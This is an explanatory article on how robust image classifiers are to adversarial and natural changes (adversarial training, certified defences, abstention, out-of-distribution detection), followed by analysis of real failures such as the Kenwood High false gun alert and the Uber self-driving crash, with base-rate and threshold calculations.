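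That took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best network, which had a robust accuracy of 59.6 per cent. To reduce the computation, the researchers did most of the training on images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with weak attacks, and then trained briefly on larger images with stronger attacks. Without these savings, training would have taken about 20 times as much computation. The network also resisted a kind of attack that was not used in training, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each value. With that limit set at 2, it correctly classified 70.4 per cent of the images, compared with 56.2 per cent for the best earlier network.

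### The price on ordinary photographs

A robust accuracy of 62 or 71 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared nearly all the 186 attack-resistant classifiers on four RobustBench lists with ordinary classifiers of the same or a closely related design. The table gives averages in per cent, and the last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the resistant classifiers lost on unaltered images.

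| Images and budget | Classifiers | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 |

The ImageNet figure is the most trustworthy, because Bunzel found an ordinary classifier of exactly the same design for all 30 networks. Individual results ranged from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39. On CIFAR-100, only ten networks had an exact match, and their average loss was 13.96 points. These averages include networks from as early as 2018, so the newest ones might lose less.

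Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets every attacked photograph wrong. Using the ImageNet averages, the attack-resistant classifier gains 46.69 points on attacked photographs and loses 8.52 on the rest. It labels more photographs correctly overall only if the attacked share is above

8.52 / (8.52 + 46.69) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 per cent. Few collections of photographs contain anything like that many adversarial examples. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, however, and an attacker is likely to choose the photographs that matter most.

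### How far can adversarial training go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much more computation would help on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images and fitted the resulting losses with a formula, which for images of perfect quality is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Even reaching the level they estimated for people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Their own best network needed just over 10²¹.

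Attack-resistant networks had more to gain from scale on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which helps explain the apparent conflict between this forecast and the large gains on ImageNet. Most earlier networks of this kind for ImageNet had learned from only about 1.3 million photographs, while CIFAR-10 researchers had already been using tens of millions of generated images. The forecast also assumes that training methods stay the same.

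Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had mislabelled, to find out why accuracy might stop at 90 per cent. They had three people and GPT-4 label them, and counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This made 727 images invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39 per cent of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A horse, for example, might now look like another animal.

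These 727 images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people no longer see the original object. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, so it still fails on about a fifth of the remaining images. The test was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and a change of 8/255 may do less to hide an object in a large photograph. The overlap also doesn't mean that attack-resistant networks see as people do, because Reznik and colleagues found that the networks' categories still differ from human ones.

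### Proof that no small change will work

AutoAttack can show only that four attacks failed. Certified methods instead prove that no change within some limit can alter the label. The best-known method that works for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed into a practical form in 2019. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change shorter than R can alter the result:

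R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is a Euclidean length, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, as before. The proof works because the attacker can only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. After a short move, the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one, so the vote cannot change much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.977, then R is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. If p is 0.6, R falls to about 0.06.

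A length of 0.5 covers a change of 127 levels to a single value, but only about a third of a level per value when the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who changes every value by 4/255 produces a change of length 6.1, far outside the guarantee. The certificate also doesn't cover stickers, unusual poses or bad weather. Nor does it show that the original label was right, so a mug labelled as a bowl can be certified to keep that label.

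Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at a length of 0.5 for 49 per cent of the ImageNet photographs they tested. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. But certification is slow because the system must classify many noisy copies of each photograph, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from those copies.

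Proofs for the usual per-value budgets are harder. One older network on the CIFAR-10 list has a provable accuracy of 32.24 per cent at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 per cent, so the proof covers nearly all the images that withstand the attack. However, the network labels only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

### Preparing for new conditions

To prepare a classifier for fog, dim rooms or tipped mugs, engineers usually start with data augmentation, altering the training images at random while keeping their labels. A program might turn, crop, darken or recolour a mug each time the image comes up, so the network can't rely on one angle or brightness. Other methods combine images. MixUp takes a weighted average of two photographs and their labels, so a picture that is 70 per cent mug and 30 per cent bowl has a target of 0.7 for "mug" and 0.3 for "bowl". CutMix pastes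 a rectangle from one photograph onto another and divides the label between them in proportion to area. Augmentation needs few extra resources, but it helps mainly with the kinds of change the engineer thought to include.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) show this limit in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They added semi-transparent patterns of coloured shapes to half of the images used to train a ResNet-50. This made the network robust to patterns with other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people labelled more than 93 per cent of the pictures correctly even when the pattern was at its strongest.

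The same study compared 36 models to test whether more training images make them more reliable. Most of its tests changed the conditions, for example with colour shifts, the coloured patterns, pasted objects, noise, blur or artistic styles, and none used gradients. The researchers measured how often a change made a model mislabel an image it had labelled correctly before. This failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training images.

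But models with more training images also tended to be larger. When the researchers separated the two effects, the formula became

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

In the formula, a tenfold increase in images now lowers the failure rate by less than half a point, while a tenfold increase in weights lowers it by about 12.5 points. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and the formula predicts a drop of only about 2 points across that whole range. The largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3 per cent. SigLIP models learned from about 155 times as many images and did almost as well.

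These 36 models also differed in design and training method, so the formula can't prove that extra weights caused the improvement. It suggests that collecting more images of the same sort helps little on its own. Images of new kinds may help more, since part of the advantage of web-trained models seems to come from training on pictures similar to the test images.

### Teaching a model which things are alike

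Some networks place a lizard near plants and fruit in their embeddings because the pictures have similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Such a network may miss the lizard when it is used to recognise animals from a few examples. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct this with human judgements of similarity.

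The researchers started from an existing collection in which people had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. A model can do the same task by comparing embeddings to find the two most similar pictures, then picking the third. Suppose a network's similarity scores are 2 for lizard and fern, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for fern and dog. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.67 that the dog is the odd one out, while most people would choose the fern.

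There were too few human judgements to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers first used them to adjust a "teacher" model. Its answers matched people's on 61.7 per cent of the test questions, close to the maximum of about 67 per cent possible given that people disagree with one another. The researchers then ran the teacher on sets of three ImageNet photographs and trained other networks to reproduce its probabilities. This training would raise the lizard's similarity to the dog and lower its similarity to the fern.

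The retrained networks agreed with people about broad categories much more often. On a new set of such questions, the original networks chose the usual human answer 36 to 57 per cent of the time, and the retrained ones 66 to 69 per cent. The retrained networks were also better at some practical tasks. When a classifier received just one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose for every network on ImageNet-A, the collection built from a classifier's failures. The largest gain there was for a network called CapPa, whose accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points, or about 1.6-fold. It therefore still mislabelled roughly three quarters of the pictures.

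The method is promising for objects in unfamiliar settings, and it needs few new human judgements. But it depends on how closely the teacher's judgements match people's, and the gains on natural photographs are not evidence of resistance to adversarial examples. Other researchers use brain recordings as the guide. *Monkey upload* describes training a network to match activity in the visual system of macaques, and notes that similar earlier work reported better resistance to attacks and to damage such as noise.

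### Declining to answer

None of these methods helps with a teapot if "teapot" is not on the classifier's list of labels. The simplest solution is for the classifier to abstain, giving no label when its highest probability is below a threshold. A person or another program can then deal with the picture.

In the invented example below, a classifier receives 1,000 photographs, of which 950 show objects on its list and 50 show other things.

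| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong, object on list | Wrong, object not on list | No answer | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 855 | 95 | 50 | 0 | 14.5% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 35 | 15 | 150 | 5.9% |
| 0.95 | 650 | 10 | 7 | 333 | 2.5% |

A threshold of 0.80 removes nearly two thirds of the errors but also discards 55 right answers. At 0.95, the classifier discards 205. The best setting depends on what mistakes cost. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the classifier should answer when

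p > 1 − (cost of no answer / cost of a wrong answer)

If checking a photograph by hand takes one minute and correcting a wrong label takes ten, the threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

A threshold still lets some teapots through because, as shown earlier, softmax gives the top label the same high probability for logits of −3, −8 and −9 as for 9, 4 and 3. One way to tell these cases apart is the energy score, which uses the sum that softmax divides by:

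score = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first set of logits has a score of about −3.0, and the second has a score of about 9.0. A low score means there is little evidence for any label on the list, so a program can reject the picture as unfamiliar. Other detectors measure how far the picture's embedding is from the embeddings of the training images.

Such detectors work well for images unlike anything on the list and less well for images that resemble something on it. OpenOOD, a benchmark from 2023, measures how often a detector gives a familiar image a higher score than an unfamiliar one, so guessing would get 50 per cent. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using only the highest softmax probability as the score got about 85 per cent when the unfamiliar images were very different from ImageNet's classes and about 76 per cent when they were similar. One of the best detectors got about 96 per cent on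 the very different images but only about 78 per cent on the similar ones.

When unfamiliar images are rare, most of a detector's warnings can also be false. Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs and found that 3.8 per cent showed nothing from the list. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of such photographs and 10 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 photographs, it flags about 34 unfamiliar ones and 96 familiar ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings are false. Thresholds also offer little protection against attacks, as described earlier.

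### Remedies that get in each other's way

Protecting a model against small changes can make it worse at recognising objects in odd positions. The clearest evidence comes from CLIP. Adversarial training from the start takes a lot of computation for such a large model, so researchers usually fine-tune it instead, training the finished model a little further on attacked ImageNet photographs, as TeCoA and FARE do. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared these two methods with ΔCLIP, an image-text model that they trained on attacked images almost throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a budget of 4/255 for the attacked images.

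| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 0 | 68.9 | 59.6 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 |

The 0 comes from a version of CLIP that takes larger images. TeCoA lowered CLIP's accuracy by less than a percentage point on ImageNet but by 29 points on ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in unusual positions. A milder version of TeCoA raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 80.1 per cent but lowered it to 47.6 per cent on ObjectNet, so testing only on ImageNet would have missed the drop.

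ΔCLIP avoided most of this loss and recognised sketches better than CLIP did. But it is also a larger model trained on more images, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the training method. The protection was also incomplete. When the researchers attacked a multimodal model built on ΔCLIP, the changes to the image could form visible writing, which misled the model much as the "iPod" note had misled the original CLIP.

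Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found a possible reason why fine-tuning does so much damage. They replaced parts of the original CLIP one by one with the corresponding parts from the FARE version. Replacing only the first layer, which converts patches into lists of numbers, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0 to 55.0 per cent on one collection of photographs. Replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7 per cent, and the remaining layers contributed little. The new first layer worked partly by blurring out fine detail. On pictures of flowers, which were not used in the fine-tuning, replacing the later layers gradually lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

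They therefore left CLIP's weights unchanged, blurred each image slightly and fixed the attention pattern in the first layer. Averaged over 16 collections, this method was 10.8 points more accurate than FARE on unaltered images and 4.4 points more accurate on attacked ones. It needed about 2,000 training images, while FARE used 1.28 million. If the result holds up against attacks designed by other researchers, much of the loss of accuracy in fine-tuned models may be avoidable.

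## What happens when a wrong label triggers an action?

The harm a wrong label does depends on what people or other programs do with it. Some schools use machine vision to search security footage for guns, and an alert can bring armed police within minutes. Self-driving cars use labels to predict where nearby objects will move. In either setting, a mistake that would lower an ImageNet score by a fraction of a point can put someone in danger.

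### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of Doritos. Gun Detect, an Omnilert program that checks the school's camera video for firearms, flagged the bag as a possible gun. The program gave a probability of 90 per cent, according to the complaint in the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Omnilert's reviewers looked at an image and forwarded the alert.

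Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

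According to the lawsuit described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars then pulled up, and several of the eight officers had their guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered the four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them, but found no weapon.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education said in a report, quoted by the Baltimore news outlet The Banner, that the program had responded to the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", as well as to a blue bag of crisps. The object stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Allen had described holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution* (2025). The position of a hand is evidence of a gun, but people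 also hold phones and snacks that way.

The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and not a person's race. Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. The inspector's reasoning does not fully settle the matter, because a program that does not take race into account can still make more errors with one group, for example if its training images included few dark-skinned hands in poor light. Comparing false alerts between groups would be a stronger test. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no study of the software can answer.

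Omnilert said at first that the image closely resembled a gun and that its system had "operated as designed". The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said that the program had done what it was supposed to do (CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). The district later retrained staff and accepted the inspector's recommendations. On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several individuals for false arrest, negligence and violations of their constitutional rights, among other claims. They want damages and an order to stop the district using Gun Detect until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on their allegations. Omnilert was more apologetic in its reply than in its first statement, saying that the students' experience "should not have happened". But it defended sending anything that could be a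 firearm to trained people, saying that missing a real gun would be the worst outcome (WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*).

### Were 99 per cent of the alerts false?

According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the inspector general's report found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to Baltimore County schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify the police. The rest include replica weapons and objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all mistakes by the software. The lawsuit cites the inspector general for a different claim, that more than 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives, meaning alerts with no gun. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents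 that figure as the inspector's own finding.

If both percentages cover the same period, about 40 of every 1,000 objects the software flagged were reported to the district, and fewer than one required the police. Real guns were therefore almost certainly a very small share of what the software flagged, though the inspector's figures don't give the exact share of false alerts.

That is what we should expect even from a good detector, because guns are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 objects people carry past the cameras are guns. A detector that catches 90 per cent of guns and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else produces

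true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts are real, although it labels 99.9 per cent of harmless objects correctly. In general, if b is the share of objects that are guns, t is the share of guns the detector catches and f is the share of other objects it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

When b is much smaller than f, nearly all the alerts are false, whatever t is. Catching every gun would raise the number of true alerts only from 9 to 10.

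The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. At that rate, each of the county's more than 7,000 cameras would average about one every 19 months, so a person watching a single camera might consider the system very reliable. But each of the county's 165 schools would average about one every two weeks.

Rare targets also affect what a probability of 90 per cent means. Suppose the program's probabilities are well calibrated (they match how often it is right) on a collection of pictures in which half show guns. There, 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a gun. If only 10 in a million objects are guns, and guns and other objects otherwise look the same as in the collection, the odds for an identical picture are

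9 × (10 / 999,990) ≈ 1 to 11,000

If the 90 per cent at Kenwood came from a collection like that, it greatly overstated the danger.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed guns

A detector sends an alert when a score passes a threshold, so an engineer can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold. But the detector will then also miss some real guns that get low scores because they are small, blurred or half hidden. The table extends the example above, assuming that the scores of guns and other objects follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

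| Harmless objects flagged | Guns caught, of 10 | Guns missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 5.4 | 4.6 | 10 | 35% |

Moving from the second row to the last removes 99 per cent of the false alerts, but the detector misses nearly half the guns, and most of its alerts are still false. Only a detector that better distinguishes guns from other objects can improve both columns at once.

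The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake, as it did when a classifier could decline to answer. If the probability p is calibrated for the place where the cameras are, the system should act when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the action it triggers. If missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as making someone check a picture needlessly, the system should send a picture to a reviewer whenever the chance that it shows a real gun is above about 0.01 per cent. If missing a gun is only nine times as bad as sending armed officers to a group of unarmed teenagers, police should be sent only when that chance is above 10 per cent. An alert with a 0.9 per cent chance of being real is well above the first threshold and well below the second. Omnilert's argument about missed guns justifies sending many alerts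 to reviewers, but it doesn't justify treating an alert as grounds for an armed response.

Home security cameras have the same problem, but a wrong label triggers a less serious response. Some now use AI to describe events in words. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, collects some of their errors. A Wyze camera in Houston warned Kristi Buckley, who was at work, that a neighbour's house was on fire, but the video showed a car's red brake lights. A Ring camera on Long Island mistook a raccoon for a bear, and a Blink camera in Florida mistook its owner, who was wearing brown clothes, for a bear. The companies say that the descriptions are usually accurate or only occasionally imprecise. These alerts frightened people, but each recipient could check the video before doing anything else.

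Lowering the threshold cannot help if the gun is not in the picture. In January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's gun detection system was active but gave no alert. The company told Undark that the shooter did not brandish the gun within view of the cameras "running visual gun detection" (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*). That leaves open whether another camera captured it. Omnilert now recommends turning detection on for all eligible cameras. A student injured in the shooting sued in May 2026, arguing that the company had not adequately disclosed the limits set by camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. The courts have not settled those claims.

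A published detection rate normally covers only guns visible on camera. If a detector catches 90 per cent of visible guns but half of all guns stay in bags and pockets until the shooting starts, it can give early warning of only 45 per cent of all guns. An executive of ZeroEyes, a competing company, told FOX 2 Detroit that its system detects brandished weapons, not concealed ones. Undark found little or no evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real schools, so it is hard to weigh their benefits against the false alarms.

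### A label that keeps changing

A wrong label can also disrupt the calculations that depend on it. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. A car can brake to a stop from that speed in roughly three seconds.

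The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and whenever the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until it was too late.

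A simplified example shows why the lost positions mattered. Suppose a person is 6.0 metres to the side of the car's path, and half a second later is 5.3 metres away. From the two positions, a program can calculate a sideways speed:

(6.0 − 5.3) / 0.5 = 1.4 metres per second

At that speed the person will reach the car's path in about 3.8 seconds (5.3 / 1.4), and the car should slow down. If the label changes at the second measurement and the program discards the first, it has only one position and cannot calculate a speed. It may then predict that the person will stay 5.3 metres away. A consistently wrong label could have done less harm, provided the program kept measuring the movement.

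Uber had also built in a delay to deal with false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up most of the remaining time. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

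### What human review caught and missed

The companies rely on human reviewers, who catch most of the detectors' mistakes. If reviewers dismiss 96 per cent of the 1,000 false alerts in the earlier example and keep all nine true ones, 40 false alerts remain, and the share of alerts that are real rises from 0.9 to 18 per cent. A second group of reviewers can raise that share further. But reviewers may also dismiss a real gun, and they have little time. Omnilert advertises that its staff can verify an alert in as little as three seconds.

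Reviewers can also repeat the software's mistake. Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before they notify a school or the police, but Jacobs concludes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed. In a message to parents, the principal warned about "pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the way the student held the clarinet may have misled both the software and the analysts. If the same picture misleads both, the analysts' check adds less protection than its average success rate implies.

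At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers passed the alert, but the district's reviewers caught the mistake within two minutes. The process then failed because their decision did not reach everyone who could act on the original picture. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, and the principal was meant to receive it only for information. The inspector general found that she opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image, and that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. She said that she noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyers say she overrode the cancellation, which implies that she knew of it, but the complaint says that she did not acknowledge the notice.

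Sending an alert to more people lets more of them check it for errors, but also raises the chance that someone will act on it after it has been cancelled. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 per cent.

The report that reached the patrol officers left out the uncertainty. The software had produced a probability, and three officials had decided there was no threat, but the officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". According to the lawsuit, they had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns. Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, says in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that people had let AI replace their own judgement.

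In the Uber crash, an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The operator was looking at a phone for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The Safety Board named this distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for weak supervision and for doing too little about complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

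The inspector general recommended that the Baltimore County district reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The app shows everyone an alert in the same format. Training helps only if people remember it during an emergency, so a change to the software could be more dependable. For example, the link in the original message could open a cancellation notice instead of the picture, so someone who reads the alert ten minutes late sees the reviewers' decision first.
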